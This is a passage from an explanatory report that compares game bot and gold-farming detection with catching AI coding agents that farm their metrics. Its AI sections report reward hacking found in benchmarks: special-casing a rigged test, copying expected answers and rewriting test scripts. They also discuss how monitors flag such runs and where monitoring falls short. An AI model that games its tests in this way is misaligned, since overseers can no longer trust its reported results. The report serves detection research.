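# What game bot detection and virtual economy policing reveal about catching AI agents that farm metrics

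## What is metric farming, and why do game operators police it?

Metric farming is raising a measured quantity, such as gold, points, tokens or a test score, by means that do not produce what the quantity should measure or reward. In an online role-playing game, for example, a program controls an account and kills the same monsters all day and night so that the account's owner can sell the gold. A coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision, farms a metric when it makes its tests pass without solving the task. Operators, the companies that run online games, have hunted for farming accounts for more than twenty years. This report also uses "operator" for whoever runs the environment in which AI agents earn their scores, and those operators have had much less practice at detecting farming.

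*You Are a Game Bot!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2016) studied accounts that game companies had banned in Lineage, Aion and Blade & Soul, three games popular in South Korea. A game bot is a program that plays in place of a person. Most of the banned accounts played for more than 130 of the 168 hours in a week, yet they owned less than ordinary accounts did. As soon as they had built up a moderate sum, they transferred it to other characters to be sold.

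*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives a small example involving a coding agent. The agent is asked to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, but the researchers have changed a test to expect that 7 is not prime, so any correct function fails. The agent can still pass the test by adding a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7, which makes the function wrong.

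In each case a computer counts the reward, repetition takes little effort, and the count can stop reflecting what it was meant to measure. Easy repetition causes much of the harm. According to Lee and colleagues, Lineage's designers expected a player to need three and a half years, at three hours a day, to reach the top rank, so wealth in the game roughly reflected the time a person had spent playing. A bot can put in those hours with almost no human effort. People who use a test suite similarly assume that the easiest way to pass it is to write working code, but an agent can try many other ways in an afternoon. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure, the share of impossible tasks that the agents passed by cheating rose from 33% to 38% on one set of tasks.

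### How a game works as an economy

A massively multiplayer online game is a virtual world that thousands of people enter at once. *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008) describes how people play one such game, World of Warcraft. The player pays a subscription (about $15 a month at the time), creates a character, and sends it out to kill monsters, mine, fish or make things. Dead monsters drop money and items. Better items make the character stronger, so wealth matters to almost all players.

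Players trade because hardly anyone makes everything they need. In Old School RuneScape, run by Jagex, characters that practise woodcutting produce logs, which players practising other crafts buy. In *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy*, Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva (2022) followed the game's central marketplace for a year and found that goods worth 4.5 trillion gold pieces changed hands on an average day. They valued this at about $6.5 million, using the price of the one item that Jagex itself sells for real money. Their data came from only about three-quarters of accounts.

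Trade between players moves money around without changing how much of it exists. The total changes only through faucets, the rules that create in-game money, and sinks, the rules that destroy it. In the space game EVE Online, the biggest faucet was bounty payouts and the biggest sink was the purchase of skill books, which removes the player's money from the game, according to EN24's *Leaky Faucets* (2017). If faucets create money faster than sinks destroy it for long, there is more money per player and prices tend to rise. CCP, the company behind the game, tracks and publishes these flows. EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) shows that total faucets grew by 17% in March 2026.

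A badly designed rule can create an unintended faucet. An exploit loop is a repeatable sequence of permitted actions that leaves a player with more value than they started with. In the simplest case, one shop sells a sword for 10 gold and another buys it for 12.

Real-money trading, the sale of in-game money or goods for cash against the game's rules, connects all this to ordinary money. According to Heeks, the buyer pays on a website, receives a message with a meeting place inside the game, and collects the gold there from one of the seller's characters. In mid-2008, 5 million RuneScape gold cost around $20. A gold farming group, an organised set of accounts that collects in-game money to sell, is behind many of these sites. Some of these groups run bots on many machines, and others hire cheap labour.

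### The harm, and how much of it there is

A bot that kills monsters around the clock keeps adding gold to the game while the supply of rare goods stays the same, so prices rise. Someone who plays for two hours in the evening still earns gold at the old rate but has to pay the higher prices. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues list bot farms among the causes of inflation in these games, along with a shortage of sinks, which remove gold from the economy, and a growing number of advanced players who produce a lot of gold. Scholten, Cowling and colleagues (2019) warn in *Unconventional Exchange* that hyperinflation can lower both player satisfaction and the developer's revenue.

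Bots also flood the market with whatever they gather. After a wave of bot bans in the game Lost Ark in January 2023, the auction house's low-level gem listings shrank from over 62,000 pages to 102, according to a player's count reported in GamesRadar+'s *Lost Ark bot ban wave knocked 200k off the MMO's player count*. Honest players who rely on selling common goods have to compete with that supply.

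Bots also crowd out human players. Operators deliberately keep valuable things scarce because competition for them is part of the appeal, and a bot never leaves the spot where they appear. Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026) describes once-crowded farming areas as largely empty after Jagex had banned over 6.2 million accounts. The article relies on reports from players and video makers, but players can see for themselves whether an area is empty.

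Frustrated players may leave and cancel their subscriptions. Lee and colleagues cite work by the economist Edward Castronova, which estimated that bots indirectly cost World of Warcraft about $18 million a year. Many operators also want to protect their own sales of items to players, which a black market undercuts.

People disagree about how large the harm is. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues cite researchers who find that some players benefit from real-money trading and others who think some of it helps the operator, while one author blames it for the decline of Lineage 2. CCP staff told PCGamesN, for *The war behind the scenes of Eve*, that a few bot networks would hardly affect the game's economy. They thought the damage came from players seeing bots and concluding that the company did nothing. That is believable for a large economy with few bots, because the inflation bots cause is proportional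 to the share of the faucets they control, whereas a single bot on a popular route can annoy hundreds of people.

### Where an operator can look for evidence

An operator can gather evidence on the player's own computer, on the network connection, or on the server that runs the game world.

Blizzard, the maker of World of Warcraft, took the first route with a program called the Warden, which ran beside the game and searched for known bot software. It could recognise only programs that Blizzard had already seen. Its more serious weakness was that it ran on the player's own computer. Some players started the game with restricted privileges so that the Warden could not inspect programs running with higher ones. Whoever controls a computer can, with enough effort, control what it reports, so operators distrust client-side evidence, which is anything that comes from the player's end. Operators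 can also ask players to pass a test for humans, but according to *A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles* (2015), such tests interrupt normal play, and some advanced bots can get past them.

Researchers found an early clue in network traffic, because home-made bots that connected directly to the server sent data with different timing from the official game program. Later bots controlled the official program instead, which largely removed the difference.

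That leaves server-side evidence, which is recorded on machines the player does not control. The server must track each character's position and possessions to run the game, so recording them requires nothing extra from the player's computer. These records form an activity log, a time-stamped account of what each player account did. In the games that Lee and colleagues studied, each entry held the type of event, the time to the millisecond, the character involved and some details. If one character gave another a sword, the log named the sword and the recipient.

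The player cannot edit this log, but it doesn't directly show whether a person or a program sent a command, such as one to swing a sword. Operators have to infer this from behavior, such as how closely one hour of play resembles the next, which Lee and colleagues call self-similarity. They can also plant a honeypot, something that an honest participant has no reason to touch, so that touching it is evidence of cheating. A honeypot could be a monster that never appears on the screen, since only a program that reads the game's memory would attack it.

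### Agents, scorers and monitors

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a search engine. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents between 4 and 18 hours for jobs like speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. A scorer, which is a program or another model, scores the agent's result. An agent is reward hacking when it gets that score by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task. AI researchers write about reward hacking more than any other form of metric farming.

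In the benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025), a coding agent works in a folder that contains the problem, a template for the solution, some test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can edit all of these files. It can copy the expected answers into its solution, or rewrite the script so that every test passes. A pass from that folder is therefore about as trustworthy as a bot owner's computer reporting that no bot is running, so the benchmark's designers keep some test cases elsewhere for comparison. Cole and colleagues go further and, like a game operator that runs its own server, do all the grading out of the agent's reach. They freeze the agent's submission and grade it in isolation, with their own untouched copy of the checking code. Across 2,912 runs, no agent raised its score by tampering with the grader. But isolation does not stop an agent from exploiting the task itself, and eight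 attempts earned some credit before the researchers set those scores to zero.

A monitor is a person, program or model that reads an agent's activity log and flags suspect runs. The log often contains little evidence of cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduced a collection of cheating runs in which a median of 0.6% of a run's commands carried out the cheating.

Four quantities describe how well a monitor, or any bot detector, performs:

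- The true-positive rate is the share of cheats that the detector flags. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried flagged 86–89% of the cheating attempts on short programming problems, and 42–65% on larger software projects.
- The false-positive rate is the share of honest participants that it flags. If a game wrongly flags 10 of its 1,000 honest players, the rate is 1%.
- The AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random cheat above a random honest case. At 0.5 it is guessing, and at 0.9 it gets the order right in nine pairs out of ten.
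- The base rate is the share of cheats in the whole population under scrutiny. Cole and colleagues found attempts at cheating in 38 of their 2,912 runs, or 1.3%.

The base rate, here the share of runs that cheat, is easy to overlook and can decide whether a detector is usable. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If a monitor with a true-positive rate of 86% and a false-positive rate of 5% had read all 2,912 runs, it would have flagged about 33 of the 38 cheats and about 144 honest runs, so fewer than one flag in five would have been correct. With a false-positive rate of 1%, just over half would have been correct. The AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common cheating is.

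Base rates also vary widely between settings. On one set of tasks that could be passed only by cheating, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed 76%. In that setting, flags from the same imaginary monitor, with its 5% false alarm rate, would be correct about 98% of the time. A measured base rate also depends on what the detector catches. Cole and colleagues had AI reviewers read every run and then checked the findings by hand, so the 38 exclude any cheats the reviewers missed.

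When a game operator flags an account by mistake, it affects a paying customer. In October 2026, Blizzard began freezing trading on accounts it suspected of real-money trading and warned that there "may be false positives" at first, according to GamesRadar+'s *World of Warcraft: Forever aims to "aggressively shut down the flow of suspicious gold"*.

### Detecting automation and detecting farming

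A bot that kills monsters and collects gold by the rules, exactly as a patient human would, is still cheating because no person is playing. A game operator can therefore often settle a case by showing that the player is a machine. This test doesn't help with AI agents, which are always machines. An agent that works exactly as a patient human engineer would has earned its score, so its operator has to check whether it is doing the work.

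Game operators distinguish farming from botting, because not every farmer is a bot. Heeks reports that gold farming employed hundreds of thousands of people, and that many of the farmers observed by journalists and researchers played their characters by hand. In EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report- June 2026* (2026), CCP's security team lists automation and the sale of in-game money as separate offences. A first automation offence can bring a temporary ban, while selling brings a permanent one. The team says some cases fit both categories, such as a program that fills the chat with advertisements for gold.

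Exploit loops show the difference between the two questions more clearly. In November 2026, players of World of Warcraft: Forever found a dungeon where they could kill the same enemies repeatedly for extremely valuable drops, earning more than 100 gold an hour. One player quoted in GamesRadar+'s *WoW Forever economy takes a hit as players go big* called it "worse than the bots" and threatened to quit unless Blizzard removed the gold. Even a perfect bot detector would not have flagged the people who did this by hand.

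Such a test is no more useful on agents. Playing more than 130 hours a week is a strong sign of a bot in Lineage, but agents are assigned to work long hours. In the runs that Cole and colleagues recorded, the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, used 86% of its allotted time on average. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the highest rate of attempted cheating at 5.3%, used 78%.

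## How can a game server recognise a bot from its activity log?

Repetition is the most useful clue in a game's activity log. A bot repeats the same short cycle until its owner stops it, while a person hunting monsters gets bored, chats, wanders off and goes to bed. Researchers have looked for this repetition in several kinds of record, usually to find out whether a program was playing. AI agents are always programs, so the useful methods for them are those that also detect farming.

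### Timing, routes and mouse movements

Some of the earliest detectors relied on the timing of players' commands. For *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues recorded 206 hours of network traffic from four people and two bot programs playing Ragnarok Online. One bot's commands tended to come at multiples of a sixteenth of a second, a pattern absent from people's commands, because a timer in the program released them. The researchers also measured how unevenly the traffic clustered at different time scales. Bot traffic was most even at a time scale of about one pass through the program's main loop. A detector that flagged a player only when both tests indicated a bot made no false detections and classified 90% of the traffic samples correctly.

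Four people are too few to show that false accusations would be rare in a real game. The researchers also recorded the traffic close to the player's computer. The internet adds small random delays before commands reach the game server, and Chen and colleagues concede that these would spoil the timing test, though not the clustering test. Both tests detect automation, so they would flag a bot that collected nothing as readily as one that collected gold.

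Movement is easier to use, because it is already in the server's log. Bots in World of Warcraft commonly followed waypoints, points on the map that their owners had recorded by walking a route once. Researchers detected these bots by reducing each character's route to a sequence of waypoints and counting how often the character travelled the same stretch. In a trial with ten people and two bot programs, the people's average settled below two passes per stretch, while the bots' average kept rising as long as they followed the same route. The researchers had told the people to concentrate on farming, so the test separated bots from people doing much the same job. The method mainly detects how exactly a machine repeats its route, although a fixed loop through good hunting grounds is also an efficient way to farm. Lee and colleagues object that a bot can easily vary its path.

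Mouse and keyboard input gave the most impressive early results. For *Battle of Botcraft* (2009), Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues recorded 55 hours of World of Warcraft played by 30 people, and 40 hours played by a popular bot called Glider in ten set-ups. Glider moved the mouse in a perfectly straight line 82% of the time, compared with 14% for people. A neural network trained on such differences needed about 40 seconds of play for each judgement. It recognised the bot 99.8% of the time and never flagged a person. With only its threshold adjusted, it also recognised a different bot, in Diablo 2, 86% of the time.

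The researchers got the perfect score for people with a setting chosen because it had produced no false flags on these recordings. Some neighbouring settings wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the human samples. At one judgement every 40 seconds, a person who plays for three hours faces about 270 of them. If 0.1% go wrong independently of one another, that person has a 24% chance of at least one false flag. The method also depends on client-side evidence, because a program on the player's computer must send the mouse data. It detects only bots, since someone who farms gold by hand for twelve hours still moves the mouse like a person.

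### Measuring self-similarity

Lee and colleagues wanted a signal that the server already records, that works in different games, and that a bot cannot avoid without earning less. Their self-similarity measure reduces a week of a player's log to one number, H, in four steps:

1. Divide the log into windows of 300 seconds and count how often each type of event occurs in each window. With four event types, a window might become the vector (0, 1, 1, 3).
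2. Take the cosine of the angle between each vector and a vector made up entirely of ones. For counts a₁ to aₙ, the cosine is (a₁ + … + aₙ) / (√n × √(a₁² + … + aₙ²)). It equals 1 if all event types occur equally often, and it falls as a few types come to dominate.
3. Calculate the standard deviation σ of the cosines, which expresses how much they vary from window to window.
4. Set H = 1 − σ/2.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the counting with four windows, and their cosines are easy to work out:

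| Window | Event counts | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 1, 3) | 5 / (2 × √11) | 0.75 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 5 / (2 × √7) | 0.94 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 3 / (2 × √3) | 0.87 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 / (2 × 1) | 0.50 |

The standard deviation of these four cosines is about 0.17, so H is about 0.92. A player whose cosine never changed would have a standard deviation of 0 and an H of 1.

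The real vectors are much longer, because the researchers kept 165 event types for Lineage, 229 for Aion and 109 for Blade & Soul. They tried windows of 300 to 1,800 seconds, and the shortest worked best. Five days of data gave slightly better results than seven, but they chose seven, or 2,016 windows of 300 seconds, to fit the games' weekly maintenance.

### Problems with the measure

H cannot fall below 0.75, although Lee and colleagues write that it is close to 1 for a very repetitive player and close to 0.5 otherwise. Counts are never negative, so every cosine lies between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of such numbers cannot exceed 0.5. This does not change how the measure ranks players, but it means that an H of 0.8 is near the bottom of the possible range.

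A more serious problem is that the cosine does not reflect which actions the player took. The vectors (0, 1, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 1, 0) have the same cosine. A player could spend one window only fishing, the next only chatting, the next only trading and the last only fighting. Each window would contain a single event type, so each cosine would be 0.5, the standard deviation would be 0 and H would be 1. This player would get a perfect score for repetition although no two windows were alike. The measure tracks whether a player's mix of actions stays equally concentrated, which usually accompanies repetition but can occur without it.

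H also depends on how continuously someone plays. Lee and colleagues use the number of windows with a cosine of zero as an extra feature, and a cosine can be zero only if the player did nothing that the researchers counted, so the data must include empty windows. If a character has a cosine of 0.6 whenever it is active and plays around the clock, H is 1. If it plays for 12 hours a day, half of its cosines are zero and H drops to 0.85. At one hour a day, H rises to 0.94 because almost all the windows are empty and therefore alike.

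Lee and colleagues noticed that characters who play very little can score high, so they added 13 other features to correct for this. These include playing time and the numbers of monsters killed, trades made and different vectors produced. They combined all of them by logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fitted coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total into an estimated probability that the player is a bot. If a feature's coefficient is positive, a higher value of that feature raises the probability.

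The coefficient for self-similarity was +1,337 in Aion, but −3.757 in Lineage and −6.469 in Blade & Soul, although one would expect it to be positive in every game. All three were statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues do not explain the signs. In Lineage, raising H from its lowest possible value to its highest would cut the odds of being a bot by a factor of about 2.6, with the other features held constant.

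That last condition may explain this. Several of the other features also capture repetition or long hours, and a regression with such overlapping features can give one of them the "wrong" sign to offset the rest. Self-similarity did separate bots from people well when the researchers used it alone. But in the full model, more self-similarity doesn't simply mean more suspicion, and an operator would find it awkward to cite those coefficients when justifying a ban to a player.

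Self-similarity is partly a sign of a machine and partly a sign of farming. The researchers trained the model to tell programs from people, but it measures the steady routine that farming requires, so a person who farmed by hand all day could score high too. Lee and colleagues also found that players with higher self-similarity tended to earn game money more often.

### How well it worked

To train and test a detector, researchers need players already labelled as bots or humans. Lee and colleagues got these labels from game masters, employees who supervise the game world and can become invisible and teleport to any character. At least two game masters watched each randomly chosen character at the same time, judged it independently and gave their reasons. The researchers kept only the characters on which the game masters fully agreed, which left 650 bots and 549 humans across the three games.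 To catch labels entered wrongly, they also trained a model on all cases but one and tested it on the one left out.

Lee and colleagues report perfect agreement between the game masters, but only because they discarded every case where the game masters disagreed. The work is careful by the standards of the field, but discarding those cases makes the test somewhat easy, because they probably included the people and bots that were hardest to tell apart.

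The researchers then divided the labelled players into ten parts, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Not everyone with a label was playing at the time, so the numbers of cases differ from those above:

| Game | Bots / humans tested | AUC, self-similarity alone | AUC, with extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | 128 / 149 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
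| Aion | 186 / 160 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Blade & Soul | 131 / 129 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The Aion figure is probably too optimistic. Game masters had labelled only 150 Aion characters, and the researchers got 346 cases from them by using the same players' logs from several periods. If one week of a player's log is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can do well just by recognising that player's habits.

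The company also used the system to ban players. In the introduction to their paper, Lee and colleagues credit it with more than 15,000 bans in Lineage in February 2015, but in a later section they give the same figure for several games since February 2013. Either way, the system ran at scale and the company trusted it. We don't know how many of those bans were right, because nobody checked the banned accounts against independent labels.

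Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some bots escaped detection. Some people play by hand for several hours and then leave a bot running for a few more, and a week of this mixed behaviour can look human. The researchers also found a large group of bots on one game server that played for less than 10 hours a week, while a typical bot played for about 160.

They had assumed that a bot could not make a profit in so few hours. A Lineage subscription cost $25 a month, or about 6 million gold on the black market. A bot earning 50,000 gold an hour, more than any bot in their data, would need 120 hours a month to cover that. But this was a new server, where gold sold for at least ten times the usual price, so a few hours were enough. The detector failed because it was tuned to the habits of ordinary bots, and the higher gold price had changed those habits.

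### Using ban lists as the truth

Having game masters watch characters one at a time is slow, so many researchers take the operator's list of banned accounts as the truth. *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) did this with 88 days of Aion logs from 2010. The logs covered 49,739 characters, and the company had identified 7,702 of them as bots. The paper's best model agreed with the company's list 96.06% of the time.

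Some of their signals measure farming more directly than anything in the mouse or traffic data. About 60% of the bots harvested more than 5,000 items a day, while people could hardly harvest 1,000. Gaining experience, items and money made up about half of the bots' actions but only a third of people's. Bots did little to earn the points that players get for defeating one another, which bring rank and prestige. These signals reflect what an account's operator wants from the game, so they would also catch a person who farmed intensively by hand.

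The model's 96% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 15% of the characters were bots and a program that called every character human would have been right about 85% of the time. The model found 74% of the accounts on the list, and 96% of the accounts it flagged were on the list.

Scoring a detector against the company's ban list is also circular, because the score measures agreement with the old system, while a new detector is most valuable where it disagrees with that system. Suppose that a game contains 1,000 bots and that the company has banned 700 of them. If a perfect detector found all 1,000, 300 of its correct detections would count as false positives, while a detector that found only the banned 700 would get a perfect score.

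Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not include every bot. They suggest that their false positives were bots the company had not yet banned, and that the bots they missed were people who only sometimes used a bot program. The first explanation has some support, because they examined the false positives week by week and found bots that harvested or played in groups. But if researchers can explain away errors in both directions, almost no result could count against the detector. Testing these explanations requires independent labels, like those from the game masters.

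Labels can also change over time. *Understand Watchdogs* (Park, Park and Kim, 2020) used Aion data covering almost the same dates and nearly the same number of players, but with 6,213 bots, about 1,500 fewer. According to the paper, staff at NCSoft, the company behind the game, read the logs of suspicious players and kept correcting the labels, for instance when a customer inquiry showed that someone was not a bot. These corrections may explain the gap, but so could different rules for selecting players. Since staff checked only these players, a bot that nobody suspected would have kept the label "human".

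A server can also look for bots without labelled examples. Son and Kim (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*, recorded how many minutes each character took to reach each new level and searched for groups of three or more with nearly identical timings. They then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to remove characters that looked human. In one of the three games they studied, this cut the number of suspects from about 92 a day to 50.

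Working without labels makes the result harder to check. Son and Kim judged success by whether the remaining members of a group shared login information, and this score improved in all three games. But part of the improvement may have occurred simply because a smaller group has fewer members who could fail to match. Nobody established how many of the removed characters were human.

*Effectiveness of bot detection method for MMORPG behavior Using Shapley additive explanations* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the AI-based detectors companies have applied to their games have proven ineffective. Developers often overlook the problem because they cannot see how the detectors reach their decisions.

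### Rare bots and false alarms

Even with perfect labels, the low base rate of bots remains a problem. Lineage had about 570,000 users in the week that Lee and colleagues examined. Suppose, with invented rates, that 2% of them are bots and that a detector catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people:

- Of the 11,400 bots, it flags 9,120.
- Of the 558,600 people, it flags 5,586.

Only 62% of the flags are correct, so if the operator banned every flagged player, more than a third of the bans would hit honest players. In the Lineage test sample, where nearly half of the players were bots, about 99% of the same detector's flags would have been correct.

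For 95% of its flags to be correct in the full game, the detector would have to flag fewer than one honest player in 1,100. The Lineage test included 149 people, far too few to distinguish a detector that good from one ten times worse. A high AUC on a few hundred cases therefore doesn't show whether an operator could safely ban players based on the detector's flags.

Published accuracy figures often make bot detectors look better than they are, because most players are human. In *Quick and easy game bot detection based on action time interval estimation*, Kang and Kim built a detector that uses how often a player performs five common actions, such as collecting an item, and the time between repetitions. On one day of Aion data, it was 97.7% accurate and flagged no humans as bots. But the test included 717 humans and only 34 bots, so labelling every player human would have been 95.5% accurate.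 The detector caught 17 of the bots.

None of the 717 people was falsely flagged, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. In a game the size of Lineage, that would mean flagging more than 2,000 honest players. Kang and Kim accept the low detection rate because they consider avoiding false flags more important than finding every bot. An operator that bans automatically has good reason to make the same choice.

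The false alarms don't fall on players at random either. Park and colleagues found that their model confused bots with heavy users, who play a great deal and collect a lot. When they gave heavy users their own category, false positives fell from 881 to 327. They designed that category after studying the model's mistakes, so the improvement may be smaller on new players. Running a similar detector again next week will tend to flag the same devoted customers, so an operator needs a different kind of evidence to clear them.

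Lee and colleagues suggest looking outside the game, for example at whether a suspect shares an internet address with known bots or has a history of payments. *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds characters moving together in games from NC, formerly NCSoft. The system passes them to human reviewers for a decision, partly because wrongful bans carry legal risks. The criteria for confirming its findings include past enforcement, so old bans still influence what counts as a bot. But the system does not learn from those criteria, so this circularity is less of a problem than in a model trained on a ban list.

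### When the game or the bots change

A detector learns from bots' past behaviour, so it can become less accurate when that behaviour changes. This can happen because a game update gives bots a better place to hunt or because their makers reprogram them. Researchers call this loss of accuracy "drift", and Lee and colleagues built a system that warns when it occurs.

The system regularly estimates each player's probability of being a bot and correlates the new estimates with the previous ones. If nothing important has changed, the same players should score high both times. To avoid reacting to small fluctuations, the system smooths the correlation with the formula zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, where xₜ is the newest correlation, zₜ is the smoothed value, and λ is the weight given to the newest correlation. For Lineage λ was 0.15, so the smoothed value responded slowly, while for Aion it was 0.95.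 When the smoothed value leaves its normal range, the system retrains the model on recent labels. If the new model's AUC is below 0.9, the system alerts the staff.

The alarm detects changes in the scores, so it can miss a rise in errors. If the model scores a new kind of bot as human from the bot's first day, the bot's scores stay low, the correlation stays high and the alarm doesn't go off. Retraining also requires fresh labels, so someone has to keep watching characters in the game.

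How quickly a detection model becomes outdated is an open question. Kang and Kim trained one version of their detector on a day of Aion data and another on a week, and neither wrongly flagged a human player over roughly the next two months. Kim and colleagues retrain every week, on the day the company adds new content, without first checking whether performance has dropped. Their system needs no labels and retrains within hours on an ordinary processor, so retraining is easier than checking whether it is needed.

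Bot makers deliberately change their bots to avoid detection, and every research group here expects them to. Kim and colleagues keep part of their criteria secret for this reason. The better defence is to use signals that a bot can fake only by becoming less productive. A bot can avoid a fixed limit on playing hours by stopping just short of it, but to lower its self-similarity it has to spend time on things that don't earn gold. Chen and colleagues simulated one way of making a bot's traffic look human and found that the bot would need about four times as long to do the same work.

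Lineage's prices give a rough idea of how much such a slowdown would reduce a bot's profit. At 50,000 gold an hour, a bot that runs for all 720 hours of a month earns 36 million gold and keeps 30 million after paying for its subscription. At a quarter of the speed, it earns 9 million and keeps 3 million, so its profit falls by 90% even if the operator never catches it. In a free-to-play game, the bot has no subscription to pay for, so its profit falls by only 75%, and its owner can make up the loss by running four times as many accounts if accounts and computers are cheap.

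Kang and Kim argue that if a bot slows down so much that it earns no more than a person, it is hard to say whether it harms other players, and the operator should first ask whether it needs to detect such a bot at all. That is sensible for a single account, but a thousand bots that each earn as much as a person still add as much gold to the game as a thousand extra players would.

Some operators build automation into their games, so permitted play can look like a bot's. In one of the two games that Kim and colleagues studied, any player can switch on a mode that keeps a character hunting near the same spot for hours. Long, repetitive play is therefore allowed in that game and, as with AI agents, doesn't prove wrongdoing. The game's reviewers also examine when characters log in, how they move and other information about them. Kim and colleagues report that checking for abnormal trades has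 been particularly effective across the company's games.

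## How do operators find accounts that farm together?

Operators find accounts that farm together by tracing who gives gold to whom. Banning a single farming account hardly hurts the group that owns it, because the account keeps little of the gold it collects and the group can register or steal another account. The gold soon reaches characters that never hunt, and a detector that looks for repetitive hunting is unlikely to flag them.

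### What a group loses in a ban

Zheng (2026), in *Pay-to-Win Power*, interviewed four people who work in gold farming in World of Warcraft Classic. One of them runs a studio with five employees and had recently lost six accounts when the game company blocked the internet address they shared. The large companies that sell gold online rarely suffer such losses because they buy gold from independent farmers and have those farmers deliver it to the customer, which puts the farmers' accounts at risk instead. The companies do lose the low-level characters that advertise in the game's chat, but they accept this as a normal part of the business.

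*Crime Scene Reconstruction* (Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2016) followed gold farming groups in Aion through ten rounds of bans in 12 weeks. The groups took on new members immediately after large rounds, and some paused recruiting and resumed later. It is unclear how many members they lost, because the paper reports that the company banned over 2,000 group members in most weeks but that the researchers identified only 3,818 members in three months.

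It matters which accounts an operator removes. Boing Boing's *Similarities between gold farming networks and drug dealing networks* (2010) quotes a study that simulated removing accounts from a network of known farmers. Removing fewer than 1% of the accounts, starting with the best connected, left most of the network connected. Removing about 5% left less than half of the accounts in the largest connected group. But the network stayed much better connected when the researchers included the farmers' trading partners, some of them ordinary players.

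### Building a trade graph

A trade graph represents each account as a node and each transfer as an arrow from the sender to the receiver, labeled with the amount. Aion's activity log has one record of each transfer for the sender and one for the receiver, and Kwon and colleagues counted a transfer only if the two records matched.

Suppose five farmers, a collector and a seller work together for a week. The farmers earn gold from monsters and give it to the collector. The collector gives it to the seller, who delivers 500,000 gold to each of nine customers. The amounts below are in thousands of gold. For simplicity, every account starts with no gold and nobody pays for supplies.

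| Account | Earned from monsters | Received from players | Given to players | Kept | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer 1 | 900 | 0 | 880 | 20 | 98% |
| Farmer 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 970 | 30 | 97% |
| Farmer 3 | 800 | 0 | 790 | 10 | 99% |
| Farmer 4 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,080 | 20 | 98% |
| Farmer 5 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,180 | 20 | 98% |
| Collector | 0 | 4,900 | 4,850 | 50 | 99% |
| Seller | 0 | 4,850 | 4,500 | 350 | 93% |

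The farmers stand out because they work all week and own almost nothing. The collector stands out because it never fights, yet receives gold from five accounts and gives nothing back. A trade graph can reveal such a group whether people or programs control the accounts.

If the operator bans all five farmers after they have delivered, it confiscates 100,000 gold, or 2% of what they earned. If it bans the seller just before the customers collect, it confiscates 4.85 million, or 97%.

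Operators can look for such go-betweens with a measure called betweenness centrality, which counts how often an account lies on the shortest route between two others. The collector lies on all 50 routes that gold can take from the five farmers to the seller and the nine customers. The seller lies on 54 routes, which run from the five farmers and the collector to the nine customers. No route passes through a farmer, because farmers send gold but don't receive any.

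A guild, which is a lasting team of players, can produce the same star when its members save up for equipment, because they all give gold to one character and get nothing back at the time. The guild's savings should eventually benefit the members who contributed, while the seller's gold goes to strangers, so an operator has to follow the gold through more than one transfer to tell the two apart.

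### Payments with nothing in return

Most of the money traded on one server of the game Aion over a month moved in one-way payments. *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?*, a 2011 paper by Woo, Kwon and colleagues, examined that month's trades and kept only the "free money" trades, in which one character gives another gold and receives nothing. These were 1.9% of all trades and involved 9.7% of the characters, but they carried 62.2% of the money, or about $62,500 out of $100,600. By those figures, the average free payment was worth about $13 and the average of all other trades about 15 cents.

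The two largest clusters in this network contained 2,205 characters. About 86% of them only received free money, as customers would, and 11% only gave it, as farmers would. Most of the remaining 3% gave to many more characters than they received from, which fits sellers who collect money from a few farmers and deliver it to many customers.

Woo and colleagues concluded that 93.4% of the free money was very likely connected with real-money trading. They inferred this from the pattern alone, because they had not yet compared their network with a list of banned accounts. Someone who gets a present from a friend also only receives, but ordinary presents would not easily explain the size of the payments.

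Gifts of money were a better clue to farming than gifts of items. Kwon and colleagues, whose paper repeats these figures, found the farmers' fan-shaped pattern throughout the network of money gifts but in only a few places among item gifts. Leaving out item gifts also removed most of the ordinary players from the network.

### From a few suspects to whole groups

Kwon and colleagues wanted to identify entire groups and each member's role. In the groups they describe, farmers give their gold to a banker and their items to a merchant. The merchant sells the items and gives the proceeds to the banker, who sells the gold for real money. Account thieves organise themselves in a similar way. *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017) traced 55 trades involving stolen accounts and found four characters that collected the goods and two that served as a bank.

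The researchers started with the three most suspicious characters, judged by how often they traded, and checked everyone within two steps of them by hand. They found 15 bankers, 92 farmers and 71 ordinary players. Since 40% of the characters they checked were ordinary players, trading with a farmer is weak evidence against anyone.

From these cases they derived stricter rules, which include the following:

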